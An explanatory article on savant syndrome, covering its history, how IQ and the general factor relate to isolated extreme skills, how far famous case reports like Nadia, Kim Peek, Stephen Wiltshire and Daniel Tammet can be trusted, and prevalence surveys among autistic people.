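# Savant syndrome and what isolated extreme abilities reveal about the structure of intelligence

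## What savant syndrome is, and what it would mean for intelligence to be one dimension

A person with savant syndrome has one or a few outstanding skills alongside autism or another developmental condition, a brain injury, or a general intellectual impairment. The skill may be playing the piano, drawing, or naming the weekday of any date in a century. Doctors have described such people since the eighteenth century. They also interest psychologists, because a person who is brilliant at one thing and impaired at most others seems hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has a single general intelligence.

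One boy's test results show the difficulty of summarising ability in a single score. *Savant syndrome* (Young, 1995), an Australian doctoral thesis based on tests of 51 people, describes an autistic boy called TR. Just before his eighth birthday, TR had an IQ of 100. An IQ summarises performance on a set of mental tests, and the population average is 100. Within that set, he earned the highest possible mark for copying patterns with coloured blocks, but poor marks for putting pictures into story order and for answering questions about everyday situations. A different set of tests, which he took three times at about the same age, gave IQs of 120, 127 and 134, and in one comparison he had a visual score of 145 and a verbal score of 98. On a scale of social maturity, also centred on 100, he scored between 69 and 83. By the age of twelve he could hear an unfamiliar piano piece and play it back,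 and Young thought his musical ability appeared to equal any in the published record on savants.

A psychologist could defend either 100 or 134 as TR's IQ, but neither score would help anyone predict how well he played the piano.

### The older term and why it went

The English physician John Langdon Down, after whom Down's syndrome is named, gave the first general description of the condition in lectures to the Medical Society of London, published as *On some of the mental affections of childhood and youth* (1887). Individual cases were already in print, including an account of the mental calculator Jedediah Buxton in a German psychology journal in 1783. Down grouped about ten cases into a class "for which the term 'idiots savants' has been given". His wording suggests that someone else coined the term, though later writers usually credit him with it.

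Down's cases, all male, resemble modern ones. One youth built model ships from drawings but could not understand a sentence until someone broke it down for him. A boy of about twelve could multiply two three-digit numbers as quickly as Down could write them down, but could not tell him his name after two and a half years of almost daily conversation. Another boy, reading Gibbon's history of Rome, skipped a line on the third page, noticed, and went back. Whenever he recited the passage afterwards, he repeated both the mistake and the correction. Down used the term "verbal adhesion" for this kind of memory, which retains words without their meaning.

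The Gibbon story gained a detail in the retelling. Treffert, an American psychiatrist who spent decades collecting cases, wrote in his review *The savant syndrome* (2009) that the boy recited the book backwards as well as forwards. Down didn't mention backwards recitation when he described the boy.

The old term, "idiot savant", was both insulting and inaccurate. "Idiot" was once a technical category, which later testers tied to an IQ below 25, and hardly any savants score that low. Treffert put almost all of them above 40, and Young cited reports that a savant skill may need a minimum IQ somewhere above 50 or 60. In 1988 Treffert proposed "savant syndrome" instead, and it became the usual term. Some authors preferred "autistic savant", but Treffert estimated that about half of savants are not autistic.

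### Which skills, and how outstanding

Savant skills cluster in a few places. Treffert counted five main areas:

- music, most often at the piano and with absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for reference
- art, usually drawing, painting or sculpture
- calendar calculation, which means naming the weekday of a given date
- mathematics, including very fast mental arithmetic and the recognition of prime numbers
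- mechanical or spatial skill, such as building intricate models or judging distances without instruments

Some savants also reportedly have a gift for languages, for telling smells or textures apart, or for knowing the time without a clock. Memory is harder to classify. Treffert thought all savants have a huge memory, while Young listed memory for facts as a separate skill. The choice matters for arguments about intelligence because someone who has memorised a calendar and someone who works out the weekday give the same answer using different abilities.

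Savant skills occur in a small, odd set of fields. Pring argued in *Savant Talent* that music, calendars, arithmetic, grammar and perspective drawing are all complicated but bound by rules. Calendar calculation is also odd because almost nobody outside the savant population learns it.

The usual way of grading savants comes from Treffert and has three levels. The lowest is what he called splinter skills, such as memorising licence plates or sports results. A talented savant has a skill that stands out against that person's own general level. A prodigious savant has a skill that would be exceptional in anyone, and Treffert guessed that fewer than 100 such people were alive and known. These grades make sense for the piano, because a savant can be compared with many other pianists. They are harder to apply to naming weekdays across two centuries, because so few people practise it that anyone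 who can do it is exceptional almost by default. It is hard to know how large the gap would be if others practised too.

The boundaries are also loose. Young pointed out that there is no agreed measure of where "talented" begins or where it becomes "prodigious", and thought prodigious savants were probably the far end of a continuum. Researchers disagree about whether splinter skills count. Young wrote that people with only splinter skills are not savants, yet by Treffert's count, the 51 people in the thesis included 12 who were prodigious, 20 who were talented and 19 who had splinter skills. A reference to the study's "51 savants" therefore includes those 19. Other researchers have used different criteria. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* lists some studies that required a skill to exceed both the person's own general level and that of other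 people of the same age, and another that required only a test score that differed greatly from the person's own general level.

### Does a savant need a low IQ?

Down described all his cases as "feeble-minded", and for most of the following century a savant was by definition someone with an intellectual impairment. Bennett (2012), in *An investigation into the clinical and cognitive correlates of savant skills*, recounted that the field reconsidered this definition after researchers reported outstanding talents in autistic people with normal or high IQs. Most researchers now apply the term to people with any developmental condition, whatever their IQ. Treffert (2013), in *Savant Syndrome*, put most savants' IQs between 50 and 70 but accepted that some are 125 or higher.

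The wider definition is kinder and probably more useful in a clinic, but it mixes people who bear on the question of general intelligence with people who don't. Suppose an autistic woman has an IQ of 125 and a superb gift for mathematics. A believer in general intelligence can easily explain her as someone who is bright overall and especially bright at one thing. TR poses little difficulty either, since no IQ test he took before the age of eight put him below average, although a test of language ability did when he was four. The only savants who directly challenge the general factor, the statistical summary of what all mental tests share, are those who have low general ability but do one difficult thing superbly.

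Even then, researchers have to show that the person's general ability is low. Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist, had a measured IQ of 58, based only on the verbal half of the test because the other half requires sight. At one concert he played along with a piece he had never heard, about three seconds behind the other pianist, taking in new notes while his hands played the earlier ones. Treffert concluded from this that the low scores could not be an accurate measure of Lemke's overall intelligence, and that people have several intelligences instead of one. But if the tests underrated Lemke's general ability, he is not an example of high skill with low general ability, and his case no longer supports the claim that there are several intelligences.

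IQ measurements can be wrong for sighted people too. The British psychologists Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor tested a savant who scored an IQ of 70 on one test and 128 on another. Young took such results as a reason to doubt that a single overall score means much for such savants.

### What the tests measure

An IQ test is a collection of smaller tests, called subtests. The Wechsler scales, which most studies of savants use, contain around a dozen. In block design, a person copies a pattern with coloured blocks. In digit span, the person repeats lists of numbers, forwards and then backwards. In other subtests, the person explains the meanings of words or the reasons behind everyday rules. The test's makers scale each subtest so that the population average is 10 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 3. They then combine the subtest scores into an IQ with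 an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and about one person in 44 scores lower.

For most people the combined score is a fair summary. In autistic people the gap between the best and worst subtest scores is often four standard deviations or more, according to work cited by Young. That is 12 points on the subtest scale, as between a 4 and a 16.

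Testers combine the subtests because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. In a large group, people who know more words than average also tend to be better than average with the blocks and to remember longer lists of digits. The correlations are far from perfect, but nearly all are positive. The English psychologist Charles Spearman pointed this out in 1904, and the finding, now called the positive manifold, has held up since.

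Spearman also developed a way to summarise the correlations between tests. It extracts one factor, called the general factor or *g*, that captures as much as possible of what the tests share. This factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a set of tests. Each test's correlation with *g* is called its loading. A test with a loading of 0.7 shares about half its variation with *g* (0.7 squared is 0.49). The other half comes from narrower abilities, practice, and luck on the day.

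How surprising a savant's skill is depends on its loading on *g*. For a person two standard deviations below average on *g*, the best guess on a test with a loading of 0.7 is a score 1.4 standard deviations below average. With a loading of 0.3, the best guess is only 0.6 below, and the real score could easily be well above average. Music may be closer to the lower loading, since Young cited old findings of only low to moderate correlations between musical skill and intelligence. Nobody has a good figure for calendar calculation, because too few people do it.

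Studies of savants also often measure inspection time, the shortest display time at which a person can reliably make a very simple visual judgement. In Young's version, a screen showed two upright lines, 22 and 27 millimetres long, joined by a crossbar, and then covered them with a masking pattern. The person had to say which line was shorter, with no reward for answering quickly. The computer shortened the display by 20 milliseconds after six correct answers and lengthened it after a single mistake, until it found the duration at which the person was right 90 per cent of the time. Psychologists use the result to measure how quickly a brain takes in information, and they like the task because it needs almost no knowledge and very little language. TR's inspection time was better than average.

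### Three claims about general intelligence

The claim that intelligence is "one dimension" can mean any of three things, and people arguing about savants tend to shift between them.

People who say intelligence is one dimension may mean only that abilities correlate positively across people, a pattern called the positive manifold. No single savant can contradict this, because it is a fact about populations. In the same way, tall people are heavier on average even though some tall people are very thin. Savants are too rare to weaken the correlations much.

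Calling intelligence one dimension may mean that some property of the brain, such as its speed, helps with every kind of thinking and so produces the correlations between test scores. The correlations alone do not prove this. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that they would also appear if every test drew on many small mental processes and different tests shared some of them. The American psychologist Howard Gardner, who believes in several separate intelligences, has attributed the correlations to skill at taking tests. A savant cannot settle this dispute, because one strong common cause and many small ones both allow occasional exceptions. But a savant can provide evidence against a particular proposed cause. If a superb musician had a very slow inspection time, then taking in information quickly could not be necessary for superb musicianship. TR's inspection time was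 fast, so that case does not provide such evidence.

Or they may mean that one person's abilities cannot differ widely in level, so that low general ability limits how well that person can do anything. A single savant would be enough to contradict this claim, provided that the skill was real and the general ability was truly low.

Spearman himself did not think intelligence was one dimension. His theory gave every test a specific factor as well as *g*, and later hierarchical theories placed families of narrower abilities under the general one. Gardner and the British psychologist Michael Howe have nevertheless presented savants as a challenge to any unified view of intelligence. Young disagreed, arguing that savant skills are mostly rigid and rule-bound, and lack the flexibility that people usually associate with intelligence. (Treffert once thought savants uncreative but later changed his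 mind.) Nettelbeck and Young (1996) set what seems the right standard in *Intelligence and savant syndrome*, which is that a theory of intelligence has to explain specific abilities, the general factor and savants.

Savants show that one ability can be far above a person's general level, and few people dispute this. But even their exceptional skills may not be completely independent of general intelligence. Pring noted that in a number of studies, savants with higher IQs tended to perform better at their skill.

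## Case reports of individual savants and how far they can be trusted

Few of the famous case reports establish both that the skill is real and that the person's general ability is low. Some describe a skill that anyone can check, but nobody managed to test the person's general ability. Others give test scores, but the evidence for the skill comes largely from relatives, journalists or television producers.

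### Nadia Chomyn's drawings

Nadia Chomyn was born in Nottingham in 1967 to Ukrainian parents. At three and a half she began drawing on the walls at home with a ballpoint pen, mostly horses, riders and cockerels in convincing perspective. At six she had a vocabulary of about ten words, which she spoke one at a time. She could not do up a buckle or use a knife and fork, according to the Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *In the Frame for January 2013* (2013).

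Elizabeth Newson of the University of Nottingham diagnosed Nadia as autistic and severely delayed at age five, and gave the case to a student, Lorna Selfe, who published a book about it in 1977. Selfe did not believe that Nadia had made the drawings her mother brought in until she watched Nadia make one. Nadia would not cooperate with most tests, and Selfe judged that she understood speech about as well as a six-month-old baby. But on a quick intelligence test in which a child draws a person, Nadia's score was equivalent to an IQ of 160.

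The Nottingham department had an unusually good sample to compare Nadia's drawings with. A newspaper had given it 24,000 children's drawings from a competition, and its staff had sorted them by age to show when children master composition and perspective. Nigel Dennis, who reviewed Selfe's book for The New York Review of Books in 1978, wrote that Nadia contradicted all 24,000.

The evidence for Nadia's skill is the best of any famous savant's, because her drawings still exist. The Bethlem archive has more than 200, all made before she turned ten. The evidence about her memory is weaker. She studied pictures in children's books and drew her own versions days later, and Dennis wrote that she never forgot anything she had seen in the original. But Selfe, who had worked with her, recorded that she sometimes left things out and added them when she saw the picture again. Everything known about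 Nadia's life before age five comes from her mother.

At seven and a half, Nadia moved to a school for autistic children, where the staff taught her language intensively. She learned to ask for things in short sentences, and her drawings became ordinary. When she was 20, she worked with an art therapist, David Henley, and drew simplified pictures much worse than those she had made at five. She spent her adult life in care and died in 2015.

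Dennis accused the psychologists of destroying a genius by teaching Nadia to talk. Selfe (1978) replied that "genius" was the wrong word, that the teaching began after she had left, and that nobody had reason to expect it to change the drawings. She suspected that a difficulty in forming concepts explained both Nadia's lack of language and her drawing, and that neither caused the other. Newson was more willing to accept that Nadia had lost part of her gift in gaining language, and thought even a little language was worth that loss.

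The timing fits Dennis's theory, but it also fits other explanations. Nadia's mother died when she was eight or nine, although Selfe thought the drawings had already declined by then. Nadia had also begun to copy the other children's pictures. Henley found so little progress in her language that he doubted it could have displaced her drawing. These changes all happened to one child within about two years, so nobody can now separate their effects.

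### Memory feats without measurements

The impairments of Kim Peek (1951–2009), the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, are well documented. He had a damaged cerebellum and no corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. He did not walk until he was four and could not button a shirt. On an IQ test he did very well on the non-verbal subtests and badly on the verbal ones, so his total score of 87 is a poor measure of either ability. That score is also less than one standard deviation below average, so it is hardly evidence of low general ability.

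Peek became famous for his memory for books, but its extent is uncertain. Newspapers reported that he could recall the contents of 12,000 books, while a scientific paper, *Iconic Mathematics*, puts the number at more than 9,000, read at about nine seconds a page. The difference suggests that nobody counted. Reading that many books is possible, since a 400-page book takes an hour at that speed. But "recall the contents" could mean reciting any page or knowing roughly what happens. A tester could have picked 20 of the books at random, asked about a random page in each, and reported how often Peek was wrong. The stories about Peek's childhood come from his father, who said that Peek was memorising books before the age of two. His father did not fully appreciate his talents until Peek was 27.

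Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic British artist, first spoke at five. He told ABC News' *Person of the Week* (2008) that his first words were a request for paper. He draws whole cities after short helicopter flights. His website describes a "perfectly scaled" drawing of four square miles of London, finished within three hours, with 12 landmarks and 200 other structures. Treffert described his five-and-a-half-yard panorama of Rome, drawn over three days after a 45-minute flight, as "impeccably accurate", building by building and column by column.

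Wiltshire's skill at drawing is beyond doubt, because he has been filmed at work and his pictures sell for thousands of dollars. The accuracy of his drawings is less certain. According to an article on his website, *A bigger picture of an artist*, he could not count, yet if a building had 148 windows he would draw exactly 148. Anyone could check such a claim against a photograph. In 2017 three neuroscientists wrote that they knew of no study that had confirmed or measured what Treffert described in the Rome drawing, and no published measurement seems to have appeared since. In 2018 *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* still used Wiltshire as its well-known example of a prodigious savant, based on a description.

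Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could choose buildings at random from aerial photographs, away from the famous landmarks, and ask people who did not know the study's purpose to score how accurately Wiltshire drew their position, height and number of windows. Trained architectural artists could take the same flight and draw the city for comparison. Wiltshire would probably do extremely well, but he would probably also make mistakes, since Pring noted that savant artists' pictures are not perfectly accurate copies and contain some invention. The mistakes would be the most useful part, because they could show whether he remembers individual buildings or fills in the ordinary ones from a general knowledge of how cities look.

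Music is easier to check, because a listener can compare a recording with the score. The best-known story about the blind pianist Leslie Lemke is that as a teenager he played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once on television, but this story comes from his adoptive family. Better evidence comes from a concert where he played a few seconds behind another pianist, since an audience was there. His IQ score is doubtful, and is still weaker evidence than the accounts of his playing.

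### Daniel Tammet and thirteen divided by 97

Daniel Tammet, a British writer, once recited 22,514 digits of pi. He has a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome, a form of autism without general intellectual impairment, and synaesthesia, in which one kind of perception automatically triggers another. He reports that every number up to 10,000 has its own shape, colour and texture, and that when he multiplies two numbers, a third shape forms between theirs, which is the answer. A 2004 television documentary, *BrainMan*, made him famous.

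In the film, Tammet divides 13 by 97 aloud. Ronald Doerfler, who writes about the history of mental arithmetic, analysed this scene on the website Dead Reckonings, in *Lightning Calculators III* (2008). Before he saw the scene, he had worked out how to tell whether Tammet was calculating or remembering.

The decimals for the fractions from 1/97 to 96/97 all repeat the same 96 digits in the same order, each from a different starting point. The decimal for 1/97 begins 0.010309, and the decimal for 13/97 begins 0.1340206185567 and then continues 010309, because after thirteen digits of long division the remainder is 1 and the remaining digits are those of 1/97. Somebody who had memorised the digits of 1/97 would therefore start 13/97 near the end of the memorised string and have to jump back to the beginning after the thirteenth digit, where Doerfler predicted a hesitation.

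Tammet recited the digits as far as 5, 6, 7 and stopped because he had lost his place. The interviewer fetched a computer that could show 32 digits, and Tammet started again. On this second attempt, the producers cut in a voice-over at the same point, and Tammet was about a dozen digits further on when his voice returned. He told the interviewer that he could go to nearly a hundred places, which is about where the digits start to repeat.

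This is good evidence, mainly because the prediction came first. If Tammet had been equally likely to stop after any of the first 32 digits, he would have had a one in 32 chance of stopping where Doerfler expected. But it is only one pause in an edited television programme. Tammet could have calculated the first thirteen digits, noticed the remainder of 1, and switched to a sequence he already knew. In either case he probably knew 1/97 by heart, as good mental calculators often do. The mathematician Alexander Aitken had learned it because audiences kept asking for it. Tammet could also have seen coloured shapes while reciting digits he had memorised.

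In his book *Moonwalking with Einstein* (2011), Joshua Foer, an American journalist who trained for memory competitions, suspected that Tammet had reached his level through long practice with the methods other competitors use. He reported that Tammet had described the number 9,412 differently at different meetings. He also found it odd that Tammet, who tested poorly at recognising faces, had once done well at a game of matching names to faces. Singh, a science writer who had been the only doubter on a jury that gave the documentary an award, reprinted much of Foer's chapter in *The Mystery of Brainman* and added a reply from Tammet.

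Tammet answered that Foer had said the number aloud in informal conversation, and that "nine four one two" gives him a different image from "nine thousand four hundred and twelve". He wrote that the game only required players to link a made-up name to a detail such as an eyebrow piercing, and that he is good at details. The second answer is more convincing, because the first is hard to reconcile with his claim that each number has its own shape. But Tammet also reported passing a standard test of synaesthesia in 2011. That test checks whether a person quickly and repeatedly gives the same colours for the same symbols, in order to detect people relying on memory or free association.

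The laboratory evidence is more careful but does not settle the matter. In *Savant memory for digits in a case of synaesthesia and Asperger syndrome*, Bor, Billington and Baron-Cohen (2008) scanned Tammet's brain while he memorised lists of digits, some with a pattern and some without. Parts of his prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were more active than in the comparison group. The comparison group remembered the patterned lists better, and their brains responded differently to them. Tammet's brain showed no such difference, and grouping the digits did not help him, as *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* also notes.

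Tammet memorises digits in an unusual way, but a trained memory competitor who turns each pair of digits into a picture might also gain little from patterns and work harder than an ordinary person. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to scan people trained in those methods on the same task. The pi record cannot separate them either. Scientific American's *Can Synesthesia in Autism Lead to Savantism?* contrasts Tammet with Lu Chao, a Chinese student who used rote memorisation to recite 67,890 digits, about three times as many as Tammet.

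In his reply, Tammet called any suggestion that savant abilities are magical "completely unfounded", and accepted that some people calculate faster or remember more digits of pi than he does. He also passed on a comment from the neuropsychologist Charles Leclerc, who thought the most interesting thing about Tammet was how general his abilities are. Tammet has published a novel, essays and translations of poetry. This breadth makes his case weak evidence against general intelligence, because even if every claim about him were true, he would be a clever man with some striking skills.

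### Practice, tricks and talent

In *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism*, Rieznik, Lebedev and Sigman (2017) criticized the whole field, using Tammet and Wiltshire as examples. The three neuroscientists, who knew of no study that had checked Wiltshire's drawing of Rome, thought researchers relied too much on anecdotes about single people, set tasks that were easier than they looked, and did not know the techniques that performers use.

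Rieznik and colleagues' best examples are two tasks that a calculating prodigy could have done from memorized tables. In one, he gave the third and fourth digits of a number raised to a power. A performer could do this without enormous multiplication by learning 990 two-digit answers, one for each combination of 90 starting numbers and 11 powers. In the other, he gave the sine of any whole-number angle to ten digits. A table of 91 numbers would be enough, since the sines of all larger angles follow from those between 0 and 90 degrees. Rieznik and colleagues did not show that he used either table, but they argued that the experimenters had not ruled it out.

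Witnesses don't reliably catch a performer's mistakes. Doerfler, on Dead Reckonings, described a show in which the American mathematician Arthur Benjamin squared three-digit numbers while four volunteers checked him with calculators. Two of his five answers were wrong, and none of the volunteers objected. Doerfler admitted that he would not have trusted his own typing enough to stop the show either.

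The critique has faults of its own. Rieznik and colleagues wrote that Doerfler had measured the speed of Tammet's recitation, when Doerfler had in fact watched a television programme. They also claimed that virtually anyone could reach the performers' level with some practice. Some evidence supports this for competitive memorisers. Another group had just trained ordinary people in memory techniques and found brain changes resembling those of memory champions, but this does not show that the claim holds for everyone with a rare skill.

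Most of their argument is about professional performers, who have good reason to hide their methods. It fits Tammet fairly well but hardly fits Nadia, who at four had a dozen words, no teacher and no act to protect, and showed no interest in what anyone thought of her pictures. Researchers also cannot always follow the advice to ask performers how they do it, because many savants cannot explain.

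Even if practice explains a savant's skill, the skill may still challenge the belief that low general ability limits all learning. Suppose that a man with an IQ of 55 can name the weekday of a given date using a table and years of repetition. His method makes the feat less mysterious, but he has still learned something difficult that most people with an IQ of 120 have not. Anyone who believes that low general ability limits all learning has to explain how he did it.

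### What one person can show

A single well-documented savant can prove that a combination of abilities is possible. Before Nadia, psychologists had good reason to think that children learn to draw realistically only after a long progression through scribbles and simple symbols, helped by language and concepts. Nadia drew realistically with almost no language, which showed that this progression is not necessary. The argument needs no statistics, but it does need solid evidence for both parts of the combination, which is why Nadia's case is more useful here than Peek's or Tammet's.

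A case report cannot show what causes the combination of traits it describes. Selfe's idea that a difficulty with concepts frees a child to draw what she sees predicts that other children with the same difficulty should also draw well. But the psychologists Tony Charman and Simon Baron-Cohen studied autistic children's drawings in 1993 and did not find that autistic children in general could skip the usual stages. Nadia's early experiences are also a poor explanation, since her sister, a year younger, lived through the same events and developed normally. Tammet has both synaesthesia and a superb memory for digits, but *Components of Attention in Grapheme-Color Synesthesia* warns against concluding that one produces the other, because many people have only one of the two.

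Famous cases cannot show how common savants are, because researchers found most of them through their fame. The neurologist Oliver Sacks recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he first heard of Wiltshire in a letter from England, after Wiltshire's drawings had already appeared in print. A screenwriter made Peek famous, and a documentary did the same for Tammet. An autistic boy who draws slightly better than his classmates is less likely to come to a researcher's attention. Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist who studies autism, told The Transmitter for its article *Extraordinary minds* that savant ability follows a bell curve, which would put the famous cases at its far end.

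A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. If a skill has a loading of 0.3 on *g*, the lower of the two loadings used earlier, and both the skill and *g* follow a bell curve, then about 80 people in a country of 67 million would be at least two standard deviations below average in general ability and at least three above average in the skill. The weak correlation alone would produce these cases, without any special condition. A journalist or psychologist could find several hundred such people across half a dozen skills, and none of them would be evidence against Spearman's theory.

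The bell curve is unreliable this far from the average, and Nadia was more extreme than this on both counts. Still, the calculation means that even a long list of remarkable people is weak evidence that anything unusual produced them. Better evidence would be more such people than chance would produce, or a concentration of them in one diagnosis. To look for either, researchers have to select people without regard to talent and then find out what each of them can do.

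## Surveys of how common savant skills are and who has them

Estimates of how many autistic people have a savant skill range from about 1% to more than 60%. Among people with intellectual disabilities as a whole, estimates are closer to 0.1%. The estimates vary so much mainly because researchers defined savant skills differently and asked different people about them.

### Savants in institutions

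In 1977 the American psychologist A. L. Hill asked the superintendents of 300 public institutions for people with intellectual disabilities how many savants they had identified. Superintendents of 111 institutions replied, covering about 90,000 residents, and reported 54 savants (Treffert and Rebedew, 2015, *The Savant Syndrome Registry*). That is 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700. Some later papers misplace the decimal point and give Hill's rate as 0.6 per cent.

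Hill probably missed many savants. All 54 came from 23 institutions. If savants had been scattered at random among 111 institutions of equal size, about 43 institutions would have had at least one. Differences in size could explain some of the clustering, but some superintendents probably also knew their residents better than others did. Hill also counted former residents, which would raise the rate a little.

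Timo Saloviita and two colleagues did a similar survey in Finland in 2000, covering 583 facilities that served 31,300 people. They also published letters in two professional journals asking for cases. They received reports of 45 savants, or 1.4 per 1,000, which is more than twice Hill's rate. Both surveys would have missed savants whose skills nobody had noticed.

Of the Finnish savants, 62 per cent could name the weekday of a given date and only 7 per cent had a musical skill. The pattern is quite different in Treffert's registry of savants, which he compiled over almost three decades from letters, emails to his website, news stories and personal contacts. From 367 people, he and Rebedew removed 44 who had no disability and four whose only ability was high intelligence, early reading or synaesthesia, leaving 319. Among those whose skills dated from childhood, music was the main skill for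 25 per cent and calendar calculation for only 5 per cent.

This difference arises partly because the registry counted one main skill per person, while the Finnish survey counted every skill. But families are probably also more likely to write to a website about a gifted pianist than about a man who can name the weekday of a given date. Treffert and Rebedew accepted that their unsolicited cases could not show how common savants are. Nobody formally corroborated the reports, and extrasensory perception is recorded as the main skill in 1 per cent of the childhood cases.

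### What parents report

The widely repeated claim that one autistic person in ten is a savant comes from the American psychologist Bernard Rimland. In 1978 he published the results of a postal questionnaire that asked parents of autistic children about any "special abilities". The parents decided what counted as special, and a few listed extrasensory perception.

Later researchers mostly used the Autism Diagnostic Interview, in which a trained interviewer asks a parent about a child's development. Six of its questions cover isolated skills in memory, music, drawing, reading, computation and visuospatial tasks such as puzzles. The interviewer records a skill as exceptional only if it is above both the child's general level and the normal level for the child's age.

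Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka used these questions in 2004. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) applied them to the Simons Simplex Collection, a research database of families with exactly one autistic child. *Cognitive Profiles of Adolescents with Parent-Reported Extraordinary Skills and Relative Strengths* (Fok and Bal, 2019) studied teenagers from the same collection. A team in Montreal used the questions for *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*.

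| Survey | Autistic people | Skills that counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 5,400 children | Any "special abilities" | 531 (10%) |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254, aged 6 to 49 | Six areas, current skills only | 33 (13%) |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744, aged 4 to 18 | Five areas, without memory, current skills only | 712 (26%) |
| Fok and Bal | 322, aged 13 to 17 | Six areas | 47% |
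| Montreal team | 254, aged 2 to 39 | Six areas, current or past skills | 159 (63%) |

Survey results depend heavily on whether memory is counted as a skill. It was by far the most common skill in Montreal, where interviewers recorded it in 52 per cent of people, against 17 per cent for music. Daniel and Menashe left memory out, which probably explains much of the gap between their 26 per cent and Fok and Bal's 47 per cent, since both studied the same collection. Skills were also more common among older people in Montreal, where 28 per cent of children aged two to five had one, compared with 78 per cent of people aged 14 or over.

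The gap between Bölte and Poustka's 13 per cent and Montreal's 63 per cent is harder to explain. Both teams asked about the same six areas, and by coincidence both studied 254 people. The Montreal researchers suggested that the earlier figure was lower because it left out skills that people had lost. But only about 5 per cent of people in the Montreal study had lost all their skills, so its rate would have stayed well above half without past skills. The Montreal group also had a higher average IQ, 87 against 73, which probably raised its rate. The two studies' interviewers also seem likely to have differed on how good a child must be to count as above normal.

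A much stricter standard gives a much lower rate. Hermelin put the true figure at one or two in 200, according to RIOT IQ (2026), a test vendor's website.

### Parents, teachers and tests

An Australian study shows how much estimates of how common savant skills are depend on who is asked. Aspect, an organisation that runs schools for autistic children, reserved the term "savant skill" for an ability that would be rare and remarkable at any age. It had separate categories for children who were in the top 10 per cent for their age and for those who were good at something only by their own standards.

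Parents and teachers of 76 pupils filled in questionnaires about exceptional skills. Fifty-three per cent of the parents reported a skill, but only 21 per cent of the teachers did. Parents and teachers agreed about individual children barely more often than chance. Clinical psychologists then interviewed 35 of the parents and teachers who had reported a skill, and concluded that 22 of the 76 children (29 per cent) had one.

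Parents may exaggerate, but they also see things that teachers don't, such as what a child draws at home. Fok and Bal checked parents' reports against a standard set of ability tests. Among teenagers with a non-verbal IQ above 70, those whose parents reported exceptional drawing or visuospatial skill scored higher on spatial tests than the rest. Reports of exceptional reading and computation also matched higher scores. Reports of exceptional memory or music did not, though standard ability tests don't measure musical ability.

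Among teenagers with a non-verbal IQ below 70, none of the skills that parents reported matched the test scores in the expected way. This group was smaller, so real differences would have been harder to detect. Still, the parents' reports have the least support in this group, which matters most to the argument about general intelligence.

### Howlin's two measures

The British psychologist Patricia Howlin and her colleagues (2009) used both parents' reports and test scores to study 137 autistic people diagnosed between the 1950s and the 1980s. They found that 39 (28.5 per cent) had a savant skill or an "exceptional cognitive skill".

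A savant skill was an outstanding skill or area of knowledge, reported by parents, that was definitely above both the person's general level and that of others of the same age. An exceptional cognitive skill was a score on any Wechsler subtest at least one standard deviation above the population average and at least two above the person's own average. On the usual subtest scale, this means a score of 13 or more that is at least six points above the person's own average, a standard TR's block design score would easily have met.

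About one person in six scores 13 or more on any given subtest, so a cognitive skill classed as exceptional may be quite ordinary by general standards. It is unusual only in being so far above the person's other scores. Someone who averages 4 but scores 13 on digit span has a very uneven profile, but not the memory needed to do well in a memory competition.

Howlin and colleagues had parents' reports for 93 people, of whom 24 had a savant skill, and Wechsler subtest scores for 87 people, of whom 23 had an exceptional cognitive skill. In total, 39 people had at least one kind of skill, so eight had both. If the two kinds were unrelated, we would expect about three to six people to have both, depending on how many of the 137 people in the study had both reports and scores. The link therefore looks weak, but the tests came on average about ten years before the parents' reports, and no Wechsler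 subtest measures music.

The 28.5 per cent figure is probably too low, because it counts the 44 people without parents' reports as having no savant skill and the 50 without subtest scores as having no exceptional cognitive skill. If the missing people resembled the others, the true share with at least one of these kinds of skill would be between 34 and 43 per cent. The Transmitter reported a similar figure by mistake, 39 people out of 93, or roughly 40 per cent. The 93 included only people with parents' reports, while some of the 39 qualified through their test scores.

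### Men and women

Most known savants are male. Hill found 89 males and 14 females in the cases published up to 1978, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio was about four to one in Treffert's registry and about 3.5 to one in both Rimland's survey and the Finnish one.

Much of this imbalance arises because clinicians diagnose autism about four times as often in males. Among autistic people, the sex difference in savant skills is small or absent. In the Simons collection, 27 per cent of boys and 22 per cent of girls had a skill, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Montreal figures were 63 and 58 per cent, with only 31 women and girls in the sample. In Howlin's study, the 32 males and seven females with skills matched the sex ratio of the whole group. Unless many of the Finnish savants were also autistic, the Finnish ratio needs another explanation, because intellectual disability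 is only somewhat more common in men.

### Is there a minimum IQ?

Autistic people with a reported skill have higher IQs on average than autistic people without one. The averages were 96 and 76 in the Simons collection, and about 90 and 80 in Montreal. The Montreal groups also had a similar gap on Raven's matrices, a non-verbal test in which people complete abstract patterns.

The averages and spreads of IQ scores in the Simons collection allow a rough estimate of how the rate of savant skills changes with IQ. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, about 11 per cent of the children with an IQ below 70 had a skill, compared with about 34 per cent of those above 70. By this estimate, most of the 712 children whom Daniel and Menashe counted as savants were not intellectually impaired.

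The definition itself produces some of this difference. Suppose drawing is scored on the same scale as IQ, and two children each score 20 points higher in drawing than in IQ. The child with an IQ of 100 scores 120 in drawing and counts as exceptional, while the child with an IQ of 60 scores 80 and does not.

The Montreal team also used a definition without this requirement. They gave 40 autistic people a difficult block design test, a test of how well they could tell musical pitches apart, or both, and counted anyone who scored at least one standard deviation above their own IQ. By this standard, 58 per cent of the autistic people had a peak, compared with 13 per cent of a group without autism. This time the people with lower IQs were more likely to qualify. So whether exceptional skills go with high or low IQ depends partly on whether researchers compare people's scores with the population's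 or with their own IQ.

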